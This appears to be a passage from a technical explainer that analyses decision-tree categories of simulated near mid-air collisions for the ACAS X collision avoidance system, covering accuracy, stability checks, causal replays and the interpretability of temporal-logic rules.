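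Changing the RA may have prevented near misses in those encounters. Or their first RAs may have come earlier, leaving more time both for changes and for the pilots to get clear. The two explanations would require different fixes, and the tree can't distinguish between them. A developer could check by comparing the time of the first RA in the two leaves.

In category 4, the high count of matching target rates indicates that the RAs come late. Lee and colleagues infer that the aircraft fly at similar altitudes without RAs early in the encounter, and that hard vertical manoeuvring near CPA then brings them together. They interpret the final test as mostly a sign that pilot 2 is flying steeply against an RA.

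The final test requires that, at some second, aircraft 2's RA target has the same sign as pilot 1's commanded rate while aircraft 2 climbs or descends at 10 feet per second or more. It doesn't compare aircraft 2's direction with its own RA. If ACAS X tells aircraft 2 to climb, pilot 2 complies, and pilot 1 is also climbing, the condition holds even though pilot 1 is the one going the wrong way. Coordination between the two systems should have sent aircraft 1 down or kept it level. The signs also match when aircraft 2 has no RA and pilot 1 commands level flight, because both are then zero.

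The team had the plots, so it may still be right about most of the encounters in this category. Its claim is easy to check on the full set, because the grammar allows a direct comparison between the sign of aircraft 2's vertical rate and the sign of its RA target. If the claim is right, the category points to the pilot model and its five-second delay.

### Category 5: crossing, then turning back

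In category 5, the aircraft cross in altitude early on, with no RA active, and begin to move apart. ACAS X predicts that they will pass safely and does not issue an RA, to avoid an unnecessary alert. The aircraft then turn back towards each other vertically. They are already close in altitude, so a gentler manoeuvre than in categories 1 to 4 is enough to cause an NMAC.

The four answers have these meanings:

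- The pilots' commanded rates always differ by less than 50 feet per second.
- Pilot 2 never responds to a current RA.
- The aircraft's vertical rates never come within 1 foot per second of each other.
- At some second when pilot 2 has five seconds of delay left, aircraft 2's vertical rate is at least 20 feet per second away from aircraft 1's RA target.

None of these tests involves altitude, so the evidence for the crossing comes entirely from the plots. The tests do show roughly when aircraft 2 gets its RA. The fourth answer is possible only if pilot 2's five-second delay began before the end of the record, and the second means that the delay had not finished by then. So in every encounter in the category, aircraft 2 must have received its RA between about nine and five seconds before CPA, instead of the usual 20 to 40.

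The timeline below applies this to the plotted example, taking the second of the NMAC as the CPA.

| Second | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | The aircraft cross in altitude with no RA active | Plot |
| After 19 | They seem to be moving apart, and ACAS X withholds an RA | The team's reading |
| 29 to 33 | Aircraft 2 gets its RA | Inferred from the tests |
| 33 | The record ends, with pilot 2 not yet responding | Tests |
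| 34 to 38 | Pilot 2 starts to comply | Inferred from the delay |
| 38 | NMAC | Plot |

Pilot 2 reacts too late to gain much vertical separation. Lee and colleagues write that a pilot who gets an RA to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute should accelerate at a quarter of *g*, about 8 feet per second squared. Reaching 1,500 feet per minute from level flight then takes about three seconds. A pilot who starts at second 34 will have moved only about 60 feet by second 38, and one already moving the wrong way will do worse. The labels on the plot show that ACAS X did send the aircraft in opposite directions and later instructed each to climb or descend faster.

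The third answer fits the description of a sudden change. For aircraft to cross, move apart and come back together, the one with the higher vertical rate must end up with the lower rate. If this change were gradual, the two rates would be nearly equal for at least a second. The records contain no such second, so the rates either reversed order between one second and the next or did so after the record ended.

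Of the six categories, this one most clearly involves a decision by the logic, because ACAS X could have issued an RA earlier and did not. That decision may still be right, because it also avoids alerting both crews whenever two aircraft cross and keep moving apart, and the category excludes those encounters. To judge the decision, a developer would have to compare the two groups in a representative sample. The pilot model also matters, since both simulated pilots turn back towards traffic that a TA might have alerted them to.

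### Category 6: when obeying the advisory closes the gap

Category 6 begins with an early RA. One aircraft crosses the other's altitude just after the other has received its first RA, while a pilot is still in the five-second delay, so an instruction that would have increased the separation now reduces it. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of choosing a direction when the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and their exact positions and intentions are uncertain.

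| Second | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 17 to 21 | Aircraft 2 gets its first RA | Inferred from the delay |
| 21 | The aircraft cross while pilot 2 is still in the delay | Plot |
| 22 to 26 | Pilot 2 starts to follow the RA | Inferred from the delay |
| By 34 | Aircraft 1 has received a crossing RA | Tests |
| 39 | NMAC | Plot |

Pilot 2 starts to comply 13 to 17 seconds before the NMAC, so a lack of time does not explain this failure, although it does explain the failure in category 5.

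The RA labels on the plot show that one aircraft gets "climb", then "crossing climb", then "increase climb", while the other gets "level off, do not climb" and then "crossing descend". The first "climb" was not a crossing RA, so that aircraft was presumably the higher of the two at the time. After the swap it was the lower one, and a climb would take it through the other aircraft's altitude. ACAS X appears to have kept the original direction and relied on the aircraft crossing a second time.

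The tests also limit how early the "crossing descend" could have taken effect. Suppose the other pilot was already climbing at 1,500 feet per minute. If the pilot instructed to descend had been complying by second 34, their commands would have differed by 50 feet per second and the encounter would have gone to the other side of the tree. With a three-second response delay, the instruction must therefore have come after about second 31, at least ten seconds after the aircraft crossed. A developer could usefully investigate why it came so late.

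None of the four tests in this category involves the response delay. Three require that the commanded rates stay within 50 feet per second of each other, that pilot 2 responds to an RA, and that aircraft 1 gets a crossing RA. The fourth requires that the "altitude difference relative to aircraft 1" be 50 feet or less for at most 21 seconds. Other rules specify an absolute difference and this one doesn't, so it probably also counts every second at which the difference is negative, however large. In that case it measures which aircraft is higher and for how long, rather than how long they are close together.

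The grammar could have expressed the team's explanation more directly:

F((absolute altitude difference ≤ 50) ∧ (pilot 2's remaining delay > 0)).

Both quantities appear elsewhere in the printed rules. The search may have missed this expression, or rejected it because many encounters with a crossing during the delay end safely. An auditor could evaluate the expression on all 10,000 records to see how much of category 6 fits the explanation and how often such a crossing happens without an NMAC.

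The ACAS X logic and the pilot model both contribute to these near misses. The logic picks the direction and is slow to revise it, while the simulated pilot waits exactly five seconds before responding and may cross the other aircraft's altitude in that time.

### The groups formed by hand

In the stress-testing paper, Lee and colleagues sorted the 18 two-aircraft NMACs by eye into four overlapping groups, but they don't say how many fall into each.

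| Group formed by hand | Closest category in the tree |
|---|---|
| Crossing in altitude during the response delay | 6 |
| Sudden aggressive manoeuvres | 1, and partly 2 |
| Manoeuvring against the RA | 4, and partly 2 |
| High turn and vertical rates | 1 to 4 for vertical rates, none for turns |

Crossing during the delay is the closest match. In the example that Lee and colleagues plot, ACAS X reverses the RA some time after the crossing, but the pilot's delay makes the reversal too late, and the NMAC occurs at second 36. The plotted encounter in category 6 ends the same way, though its RA labels show no reversal, so the problem seems to be how late the correction comes, whatever its form.

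Sudden aggressive manoeuvres closely resemble category 1. Two level aircraft are about to pass safely at different altitudes when one accelerates towards the other. Lee and colleagues add that a designer could tune ACAS X to intervene before such a manoeuvre, but that this would produce more alerts for all other aircraft.

The earlier work provides information about manoeuvring against the RA that the tree does not. Pilots in this group flew opposite to the RA for the length of the delay and then complied. ACAS X resolved most of these encounters, and usually only a very aggressive manoeuvre led to an NMAC. If category 4 consists mainly of such encounters, it describes the extreme cases of a problem that the system mostly handles.

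The tree's clearest additions are categories 3 and 5. Category 5 would fit loosely into Lee and colleagues' group of NMACs caused by well-timed vertical manoeuvres, but they don't describe aircraft that cross without an RA and then turn back. They had only 18 near misses, so they may not have had an example. The logic also changed between prototypes 0.8.5 and 0.9.8, which could have introduced or removed a kind of failure. The tree's tests can also sort new encounters automatically, unlike a description such as "sudden aggressive manoeuvres".

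### Why turns are missing

The biggest omission from the six NMAC categories is turns, since none of the 13 tests that lead to them uses heading, turn rate or horizontal distance. In one of the hand-sorted near misses, aircraft 2 turns at about 1.5 times the standard rate while aircraft 1 descends steeply. The turn shortens the time to CPA and leaves the aircraft almost head-on, and the NMAC occurs at second 48 without ACAS X attempting a reversal. ACAS X has to estimate an intruder's path from its distance, bearing and altitude, which makes a sharp turn hard to anticipate.

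Turns may still matter in the 863 NMACs. The tree separates NMACs from other encounters by their differences, so it would miss a cause common to both groups. If the stress tests steered most pairs of aircraft towards each other horizontally, turns would be about as frequent in the encounters that ended safely. The plots could not have shown the turns either, because Lee and colleagues plotted only altitude or vertical rate against time. The earlier team also had a view of each encounter from above.

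Most of the hand-sorted near misses had several causes. In the crossing example, the aircraft were also turning towards each other, and aircraft 1 had made two vertical manoeuvres before its first RA. A path of four tests can describe such a combination only if each part helps to separate NMACs from other encounters.

Some near misses may not fall into any NMAC category. In later tests of prototype 0.10.3, Lee and colleagues found a near miss in which the aircraft manoeuvred only horizontally. The aircraft tightened their turns towards each other at second 25, received crossing RAs nine seconds before the NMAC, and had too little time to cross safely. Lee and colleagues doubted that aircraft would ever reach those starting positions.

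If both aircraft were flying level until they responded, the commanded rates would stay within 50 feet per second of each other, pilot 2 would not respond before the record ended, and the vertical rates would match. Those three answers lead to a part of the tree where both leaves are labeled "no NMAC", so a developer who studied only the six categories would not see this encounter.

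## Checking whether the explanations hold

A category such as "the aircraft cross in altitude while the pilot is still reacting" can mislead if the rule behind it fails on new encounters, changes when the dataset changes slightly, or describes a side effect of the failure instead of its cause. Engineers may also misread the rule. Lee and colleagues scored their trees on unseen encounters and measured how long the rules were. They also relearned the tree on 20 random samples of the data, but they don't report whether the categories stayed the same. They don't report replaying encounters with something changed, or asking readers outside the team what the rules mean.

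### Scores on unseen encounters

For the 2018 version, the team randomly split the 10,000 encounters 20 times, each time training on 70% and testing on the other 30%, with the same share of NMACs in both parts. The best trees, built with genetic programming, classified 95.87% of the test encounters correctly on average. A program that always answers "no NMAC" would get 91.37% right, so the trees roughly halved the error rate, from 8.63% to 4.13%.

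Recall and precision are more informative. *Recall* is the share of NMACs that the tree labels as NMACs, and *precision* is the share of its NMAC labels that are correct. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The 2018 version reports only *macro* averages, each of which is the plain mean of the score for NMACs and the score for other encounters. The macro F1 is 0.8779 and the macro recall is 0.9053. Since the tree does much better on the other encounters, which are more common, both averages are higher than its scores for NMACs alone.

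The separate figures can be worked out. Let r₁ be the recall for NMACs and r₀ the recall for the other encounters. The macro recall and the accuracy then give two equations:

r₁ + r₀ = 2 × 0.9053 = 1.8106

0.0863 r₁ + 0.9137 r₀ = 0.9587

The solution is r₁ = 0.841 and r₀ = 0.970. In a test set of 3,000 encounters, that looks like this:

| | Labeled NMAC | Labeled no NMAC | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
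| NMAC | 218 | 41 | 259 |
| No NMAC | 83 | 2,658 | 2,741 |

Recall for NMACs is therefore about 84%, and precision is 218 / 301, or about 72%. These counts imply a macro F1 of 0.878, which agrees with the printed value. (The match isn't guaranteed to be exact, because the printed scores are averages over 20 trials.)

The random split may make the test easier than it looks. If several encounters came from stress-test searches with the same starting positions, near-copies could end up in both the training and test sets. Neither version gives the number of starting positions. An auditor who has the logs should keep all encounters with the same starting positions in the same set.

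### How strong the baselines were

Lee and colleagues compared the grammar-based tree with three standard methods from scikit-learn, a Python library: an ordinary decision tree; a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees (here 64); and Gaussian naive Bayes, which treats every value as independent evidence and assumes that it follows a bell curve. The last two columns below come from the same calculation as above.

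| Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Recall for NMACs | Precision for NMACs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar-based tree | 95.87% | 0.8779 | 84% | 72% |
| Ordinary tree | 93.78% | 0.8038 | 65% | 64% |
| Random forest | 92.51% | 0.6130 | 16% | 86% |
| Naive Bayes | 87.05% | 0.7126 | 76% | 38% |
| Always "no NMAC" | 91.37% | 0.4775 | 0% | – |

The grammar-based tree clearly outperforms the standard methods, but they were weak baselines. They can't take a time series as input, so the team joined the seconds of each record end to end and padded shorter records with zeros. Each record becomes a row of up to 3,850 numbers, in which "vertical rate at second 23" and "vertical rate at second 24" are unrelated columns. A tree of depth four can use at most 15 of these columns.

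The random forest was also restricted to a random selection of the columns at each split. Lee and colleagues blame its poor result on this, because few of the attributes help to predict an NMAC. The depth limit of four probably hurt too. It keeps a single tree readable, but nobody reads a forest of 64 trees, and forests normally use much deeper ones. The forest also seems to have applied the NMAC label too sparingly, given how rare NMACs are. It identified only 16% of them, but about 86% of its NMAC labels were correct. Lowering the threshold for an NMAC label might have helped a great deal. On the sign-language recordings, where the team used 32 trees of depth six, the forest scored 98.38% and the grammar-based tree 98.68%.

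A better test would give an ordinary tree the minimum and maximum of each attribute over the record. F(vertical rate < 2) is true exactly when the minimum vertical rate is below 2, and G(vertical rate < 2) when the maximum is. This tree could therefore express the simplest temporal rules, and any remaining gap would show what the rest of the grammar adds. Dedicated time-series classifiers would also make a good comparison. Ferfoglia and colleagues plan to compare their temporal-logic classifier with a broad set of these, including black-box ones.

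A strong black-box classifier would also help to judge the explanations. If it identified 99% of the NMACs from the same records, the 16% that the tree misses would contain patterns that the tree's rules don't capture. If it also identified only about 84%, the other NMACs might depend on what happens in the last five seconds, which no rule can use if the records end before then.

### The 2017 scores are training scores

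The 2017 version reports slightly higher figures, with 96.71% accuracy, an F1 of 0.8231, 88.75% recall and 76.88% precision. In that version, Lee and colleagues trained the trees on the entire dataset to give the learner more examples, and they don't mention any held-out encounters. The scores therefore appear to show how well the trees fit the encounters they were trained on, and should not go in the same table as the other version's scores.

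The F1 values are not comparable either. The 2017 precision and recall imply about 97 missed NMACs and 230 false alarms, or 96.7% accuracy, which matches the printed accuracy only if precision and recall refer to NMACs alone. Calculated the same way, the 2018 tree's F1 is about 0.78 rather than the printed 0.88. The F1 for NMACs therefore fell from 0.82 to 0.78 between the versions, although the printed values seem to show a rise. One would expect a drop of that size when moving from familiar encounters to new ones, and it suggests only mild overfitting. The comparison is rough because the second version also had more attributes.

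The six sets of rules printed in 2017 come from a single tree. The 20-trial averages don't describe that tree, and nobody has published a held-out score for those rules.

### The same tree at a realistic rate

NMACs make up 8.63% of the dataset. In the Lincoln Laboratory encounter model, the rate with a later ACAS Xa prototype was 1.744 × 10⁻⁴, or about one encounter in 5,700. Suppose that the tree had the same recall and the same false-alarm rate (3.0%) there. In a million encounters:

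- about 174 would be NMACs, and the tree would label 147 of them correctly;
- about 999,800 would not be NMACs, and the tree would label about 30,200 of those as NMACs anyway.

Only 147 of roughly 30,300 NMAC labels would be correct, so precision would fall from 72% to about 0.5%. This is because the tree would have far more safe encounters to mislabel, even though it would recognise NMACs as well as before. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten is a collision, so fewer than one NMAC label in 2,000 would correspond to a collision.

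The main assumption is that the false-alarm rate stays the same in ordinary encounters. It would probably be lower, because the safe encounters in the dataset came from stress tests, which push aircraft towards each other, and ordinary encounters may look much less like NMACs. But the rate would have to fall about 200-fold, to one in 6,800, before even half the labels were correct.

The tree would also be hard to use as a warning system in practice. If each record ends five seconds before CPA, as in 2017, finding that point requires knowing when CPA occurs, which is certain in flight only afterwards. A category describes failures that happened in a simulator and doesn't predict danger for an aircraft that matches it.

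### What two encounters can show

Category 1 has only two encounters. Even if both are NMACs, that is too few to show that encounters which pass these four tests always end in an NMAC.

If the true share of NMACs among such encounters is p, the chance that both are NMACs is p², which is 2.5% when p is 0.158. The usual exact 95% interval for the true share therefore runs from about 16% to 100%. The lower end would be 48% with five NMACs out of five, and 83% with 20 out of 20.

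Even the wide interval is too generous, because it assumes that someone chose the rule before looking at the encounters. The learner did the opposite: it tried many expressions and kept the one with the best score. Two encounters drawn at random from the dataset are both NMACs with a probability of 0.0863², or about 0.7%. If 1,000 of the expressions in a search each singled out a different random pair, about seven would find two NMACs by luck alone. (The 1,000 is invented.)

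The held-out test doesn't help with such small categories. A category with two encounters in 10,000 will have fewer than one, on average, in a test set of 3,000, so its rule could be completely wrong without changing the measured accuracy. Finding another 20 examples would take about 100,000 new encounters from the same source. For category 1, the plots are better evidence than the rule, because the explanation they support (a manoeuvre too late for the pilot to respond to) doesn't depend on the number of cases.

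### Would other data give the same tree?

Decision trees are often unstable. If two expressions have almost the same score at the root, swapping a few records can change which one is chosen. Every test below then splits different groups of encounters, and the whole tree may change while its accuracy hardly does. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to know how many kinds of NMAC there are, though only a minor one for someone who just wants predictions.

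The categories may depend on which tree was learned. In the 2018 tests, random search was almost as accurate as genetic programming, so many different trees may have nearly the same score. Lee and colleagues learned 20 trees with each method, each from a different random 70% of the encounters, but they report average scores and don't say whether the trees contained similar categories. The two versions of the study describe categories 1, 5 and 6 in much the same way, but this probably isn't independent confirmation. The plotted examples have the same timings in both versions (for category 5, a crossing at second 19 and an NMAC at second 38), so the categories probably come from the same tree.

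The standard check is the *bootstrap*:

1. Draw 10,000 records at random from the dataset, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and about 37% don't appear at all.
2. Learn a new tree from this sample.
3. Run all 863 original NMACs through the new tree and note which leaf each one reaches.
4. Repeat this, say, 100 times.

An auditor should compare the groups rather than the wording of the rules, because two expressions that look different may pick out the same encounters. For every pair of NMACs in category 6, the auditor could count how many of the new trees keep them together. The category is probably a real feature of the dataset if the typical count is 90 out of 100, and probably an accident of one run if it is 30. The auditor should also check that pairs from different categories usually end up apart, since a tree that put every NMAC in one leaf would keep all pairs together.

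Category 1 can't do well on this test because it has two encounters. Only about 40% of bootstrap samples include both, and the others give the learner at most one of them.

The search involves randomness, so it is also worth relearning the tree several times on the unchanged data. If the categories still change, the search is the cause, and a longer search may fix the problem. These checks need no new simulations, only a tree learner such as GBDTs.jl.

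### Association and cause

If a category passes all of these tests, its rule reliably separates NMACs from other encounters in the simulator, but it may still not explain why the NMACs happen.

One of the tests for category 5 is that pilot 2 never responds to a current RA, but this doesn't show that unresponsive pilots are to blame. The aircraft turn back towards each other late, and the RA then comes too late for a response. The missing response may be a result of the late turn, or it may be what makes the turn dangerous. The records don't show which, because the late turn, the late RA and the missing response occur together in all of them.

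A simulator can, because an analyst can run the same encounter again with one thing changed. For category 6, the suspected cause is that the aircraft cross in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay. The test would go like this:

1. Take every NMAC in the category, and save the starting positions and what each pilot intended to do at each second.
2. Run each encounter again with these inputs, but cut the first response delay from five seconds to one.
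3. Count how many NMACs disappear.
4. Make the same change in the other categories and in the safe encounters.

If the explanation is right, shortening the pilot's delay should remove most of the NMACs in category 6, and a larger share than in categories with a different explanation. Including the safe encounters matters because a shorter delay could cause new NMACs among them. Saving the intended commands is safer than reusing the random seeds, because an earlier reaction changes the aircraft's motion, and the same seed might then produce a different manoeuvre.

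An NMAC is defined by sharp limits, so an encounter just inside them may stop being an NMAC after almost any change. The analyst should therefore also test a control, a change that ought not to matter, such as starting one aircraft 50 feet higher. If the shorter delay removes 65% of the NMACs and the control removes 60%, the delay explains very little.

One can also keep the encounter the same and change the collision avoidance system. In their stress-testing paper, Lee and colleagues mention earlier work that replayed scenarios from a new system on an older one. They also extend their search to run two simulators side by side and look for likely paths on which one system fails and the other doesn't. If TCAS avoids an NMAC that ACAS X doesn't, the pilots' manoeuvres alone did not make it inevitable. The comparison still doesn't identify the decision that went wrong, because the two systems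 differ in so many ways.

Neither version of the tree study reports such replays. The causal claims in the published descriptions are expert interpretation. They may well be right, but the tree's accuracy is not evidence for them.

### Using the tree to choose the next experiment

Software engineers have automated part of this process. The Debugging Book, an interactive textbook, explains a tool called Alhazen, which Kampmann and colleagues introduced in 2020. Alhazen learns a decision tree that describes which inputs make a program fail. It then uses the tree to choose new inputs, runs the program on them, adds the results to the data and learns a new tree.

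The book's example is a calculator with a planted bug that makes the square root function crash for numbers from −42 to −12. Alhazen starts with only two inputs, sqrt(−16), which crashes, and sqrt(4), which doesn't. Many rules fit these two results. The crash could come from the minus sign, the digit 6, or having two digits. A test such as sqrt(−100), which doesn't crash, rules out the minus sign alone as the cause.

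After a run with a limit of 20 rounds, the tree's explanation is that the square root function fails for inputs between about −42.7 and −11.8. That is very close to the truth, but the tree also starts with an unnecessary test of whether the leading digit is below 4.5. Every number in the range does begin with 1, 2, 3 or 4, so the test is correct, but the leading digit has nothing to do with the bug. Anyone can see that here from the source code, but with ACAS X, a test like this could easily end up in a report as a finding. New examples improve a rule's boundaries and eliminate many false leads, but they can't remove a condition that is always present when the failure occurs.

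Corso and Kochenderfer do something similar for a simulated self-driving car. Their software turns a temporal-logic expression into limits on the random disturbances. For example, if the expression requires a value to exceed 10 at some point, the software picks one moment at random and applies the limit only there. It then draws new disturbances within the limits, runs 500 trials and counts how many end in a collision. In a scenario where the car turns left across oncoming traffic, the best expressions produced at least ten times as many collisions as the importance-sampling baseline. Producing new collisions is a demanding test, because an expression that fits its training examples only by luck will produce few of them.

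Generating new encounters that fit a category would be harder for ACAS X. Corso and Kochenderfer's expressions describe the disturbances, which the software chooses. Most of the ACAS X rules describe results of the simulation, such as the altitude difference or the target rate of an RA, and nobody can set those in advance. The simplest solution is to run many new encounters, keep the ones that pass all four tests of a category, and calculate what share are NMACs. This works well for large categories. For rare ones, researchers could search for encounters that satisfy the rule, as adaptive stress testing does for NMACs.

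### Short rules are not always clear rules

A correct explanation can still be useless if its readers misunderstand it. Lee and colleagues measured interpretability by size. In 2018 they counted the symbols in each rule, so F(advisory ∧ responding) has four. Rules averaged 5.38 symbols with genetic programming and 5.54 with random search. In 2017 they counted the characters in a rule and the steps needed to build it.

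It is reasonable to keep rules small, but size has obvious gaps as a measure. It covers one rule at a time, while a category needs four, so at the average length the reader has to combine more than 20 symbols. It also omits the "false" in front of most of the printed rules and counts all symbols equally, although "at some point" is much easier to understand than "whenever". One rule for category 2 has 13 symbols by the 2018 count, but in English it is 45 words long, includes "it is not true that", and has "false" in front of the whole sentence.

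The learner also penalises long rules during its search, so low scores show that the penalty worked but not whether people understand the result.

### What happens when people try to check temporal logic

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, tested this with people in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*. They first looked at 25 papers that described temporal logic as interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors. They cite Bombara and Belta's tree learner as an example of work that assumes temporal logic is interpretable.

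They then recruited 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods (the use of mathematical logic to specify and check systems). Each participant saw 30 situations from a capture-the-flag game on a grid, and rules in signal temporal logic that limited what the blue team could do. Participants had to decide whether blue would win with any plan that followed the rules. They could answer yes, no because blue could lose, or no because no plan could satisfy the rules.

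On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%. Some of the details are more worrying for the decision trees than the average:

- Participants saw the rules as formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy.
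- Longer and more deeply nested rules were not significantly harder, at least between 17 and 49 symbols. This gives no support to using length as a measure of clarity.
- People tended to approve the rules. When blue could lose, they were wrong more often than right.
- Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

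Siu told MIT News that the claim of interpretability might hold in some abstract sense, but "not for anything close to practical system validation".

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the results with active learning. Each of their 55 participants judged ten sets of rules, choosing between two possible answers each time. One group only answered. The other two groups first drew example paths meant to obey the rules, and one of them got feedback on whether its paths did. Overall accuracy was 65%, where guessing would give 50%. It was 62% for the group that only answered, 66% for drawing without feedback and 67% for drawing with feedback, and the differences were not significant. The groups that drew paths took about twice as long.

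Without feedback, 34% of the paths people drew broke the rules they were meant to illustrate. Correct examples could mislead people too. When the rules allowed blue to lose, participants who gave the wrong answer were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed the rules. They had found ways to win and apparently concluded that blue always would. An engineer takes the same kind of risk by accepting an explanation for a whole category after checking that it fits five plots from that category.

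These results don't apply directly to ACAS X. Participants had to imagine every plan that a set of rules allows, which is much harder than understanding a description of past encounters. Most of them were also new to the subject, while the readers of the ACAS X categories are aviation specialists who can run any rule on the data.

Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study, by Greenman and others, that is closer to what those specialists do. In it, students and researchers trained in temporal logic decided whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula. They did better than the capture-the-flag players, but found it harder to recognise sequences that did not satisfy the formula. The same study found that people translated formulas into English fairly well but had more trouble translating English into formulas. This is encouraging for decision trees, because their readers only need to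 understand what a rule means.

Still, experts can also read too much into a rule. The published description of category 4 seems to do this when it says that pilot 2 flies against an RA, because the rule's tests don't establish that.

Several groups are working on better ways to present temporal logic. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, a tool for people with no training in logic. Users choose a starting situation, an end and a condition from menus, and the tool shows them matching video clips. Its designers chose menus because they judged that teaching the full language would take too long and found in pilot studies that free-text questions were too vague. In *Augmenting, Not Replacing*, Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025) had students interpret formulas with and without explanations written by a language model, then used the results to improve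 the explanations. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses language models to explain how the parts of a formula correspond to parts of the original sentence, and also discusses drawing formulas as timelines.

A language model could turn "false: whenever it is not true that" into a normal sentence, but the new sentence might mean something slightly different. To check, someone could translate it back into logic without seeing the original rule, run both rules on all 10,000 encounters, and look at any where the results differ.

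Better examples might help more than better wording. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people borderline cases, which software can find by measuring how narrowly each satisfies the rules. For an NMAC category, the most useful additions would be the safe encounters that pass all four tests. By the 2018 figures, these make up more than a quarter of the encounters the tree labels as NMACs, and a reader who sees only actual NMACs won't know about them.

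Researchers could also easily test the rules on the people who are supposed to use them. They could give ACAS X engineers the printed rules and 30 encounters the engineers haven't seen, and ask which category each encounter belongs to. Running the rules gives the correct answers, so the test would require little more than the engineers' time.

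## Using the findings to validate and improve ACAS X

Once developers agree that a category is real, they can change the logic, accept the near misses as rare or unavoidable, or correct the simulator if the encounters are unrealistic. They can't decide using the tree alone, because the choice depends mostly on how often such encounters occur and how many extra alerts a fix would cause.

### From a category to a decision

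The six categories call for different decisions. The developers can accept category 1 if, as Lee and colleagues suspect, no reasonable system could prevent its last-second climbs and real pilots almost never fly this way. Category 2, in which both pilots manoeuvre towards each other at the same time, is more a reason to add the effect of traffic advisories to the simulator.

Category 6 is the best candidate for a change to the logic. The aircraft swap altitudes during the pilot's response delay, and ACAS X seems slow to revise its instructions. A team could take this finding to a decision as follows:

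1. The analyst gives the designers the rule and every encounter that satisfies it, including those that ended safely.
2. Software applies the rule to a direct sample of encounters, to find out how common they are and what share end in an NMAC.
3. The analyst replays the NMACs with a shorter delay or an earlier revision of the RA, to test the suspected cause.
4. The designers change a cost, recompute the table and rerun the whole evaluation.
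5. They keep the change only if the NMACs it prevents are worth the additional alerts and reversals.

The published studies used expert judgement instead of step 2. Lee and colleagues call category 6 operationally rare because the positions and timing have to coincide, but they give no frequency.

### The tuning cycle

Steps 4 and 5 follow the routine in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013). The ACAS X team tuned the logic nine times in 15 months to prepare for a flight test in August 2013. For comparison, TCAS version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes.

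In each round, the team computed a new table and ran ACAS X and TCAS on the same encounters. It measured safety on millions of encounters drawn from statistical models, and alerts on more than 100,000 real encounters that had triggered TCAS in 21 busy terminal areas. The team then ranked the weaknesses, worked out which costs affected them, and adjusted those costs or added new ones.

The target was for ACAS X to match or beat TCAS on every metric, but the first version issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter, it reversed its instruction ten times in 21 seconds. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. By the last round, ACAS X reversed 68% less often than TCAS according to the text, or 65% according to the summary table.

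Alerts needed a similar correction. The first three versions alerted less often than TCAS overall but issued more of the disruptive alerts that tell pilots to climb or descend. The team raised the general penalty for alerting and added a penalty that grew with the gap between the aircraft's current vertical rate and the advised one. The last version issued 28% fewer of these disruptive alerts than TCAS. It missed one target, strengthening RAs 6% more often than TCAS, which Holland and colleagues attribute to a deliberate choice to start with the mildest safe instruction.

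Tree categories could save some of the manual review in this cycle. Team members looked through hundreds of encounters by hand. When they found undesirable behaviour, they described it in general terms and had software count it across the whole dataset. For example, they considered a reversal acceptable only if the intruder had manoeuvred after the first RA. A tree category is already a general description that software can apply.

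The team also separated *induced* NMACs, which happen only because the system intervened, from *unresolved* ones, which happen with or without it. The team gave more attention to induced NMACs, which made up more than half of the NMACs that remained with the last version of ACAS X (0.81 of the 1.48 percentage points in its risk ratio). The tree study used a single NMAC label for both kinds. Replaying its 863 NMACs with the same intended manoeuvres but no collision avoidance system would separate them with little extra work. A category made up mostly of induced NMACs would be a much stronger reason to examine the logic.

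The 2013 risk ratio was 59% below that of TCAS. On the same US traffic model, the advantage of the later prototype 0.10.3 was only about 20%. The simulation settings may have differed, so the smaller difference doesn't prove that later changes reduced safety, but the 59% figure shouldn't be applied to later versions.

### Whether a category ever led to a change

The 15-month cycle ended years before the tree study, which used prototype 0.9.8. Holland and colleagues still listed comprehensive stress testing as future work. Evidence that the trees affected the design must therefore come from elsewhere, and there is little of it. In the 2018 version, Lee and colleagues write that the results "were used to inform the development of ACAS X". In the 2017 version, they thank staff at the FAA and Lincoln Laboratory for feedback, so people close to the project probably knew about the work. They do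 not identify a cost, table or requirement in either version that anyone changed because of a category.

The validation section of the 2025 review by Katz and colleagues covers Monte Carlo simulation, stress testing, formal methods and flight tests, but not decision trees. The categories may still have influenced discussions or helped the team accept some NMACs as unavoidable. Showing that a category led to a change would require an entry in the project's change records that links the two.

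### Three aircraft with the same instruction

The record is clearer for a failure involving three aircraft. In their stress-testing paper, Lee and colleagues ran adaptive stress testing from 100 initial configurations of three aircraft and found NMACs from 25. The aircraft began evenly spaced on a circle and flew towards its centre, with random speeds, altitudes and vertical rates, so that they would meet after about 40 seconds. These configurations didn't come from radar data, and the search had half as many iterations as the two-aircraft search, so the 25% isn't comparable with the 18% for two aircraft.

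In several of these NMACs, all three aircraft received a "multithreat" RA with the same target vertical rate. The pilots complied, and the aircraft kept converging without gaining vertical separation. In the plotted example, the NMAC occurred at second 38.

This happens because aircraft coordinate in pairs. In each pair, a message such as "do not climb" or "do not descend" determines which aircraft will pass above the other. Suppose that A is to pass above both B and C, and B is to pass above C. Only B gets conflicting messages, "do not climb" from A and "do not descend" from C. B stays level, and the others go around it.

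Suppose A is to pass above B, B above C, and C above A. Each agreement makes sense for its pair, but no order of altitudes satisfies all three. Every aircraft gets one message not to climb and another not to descend, so all three follow the same vertical rate.

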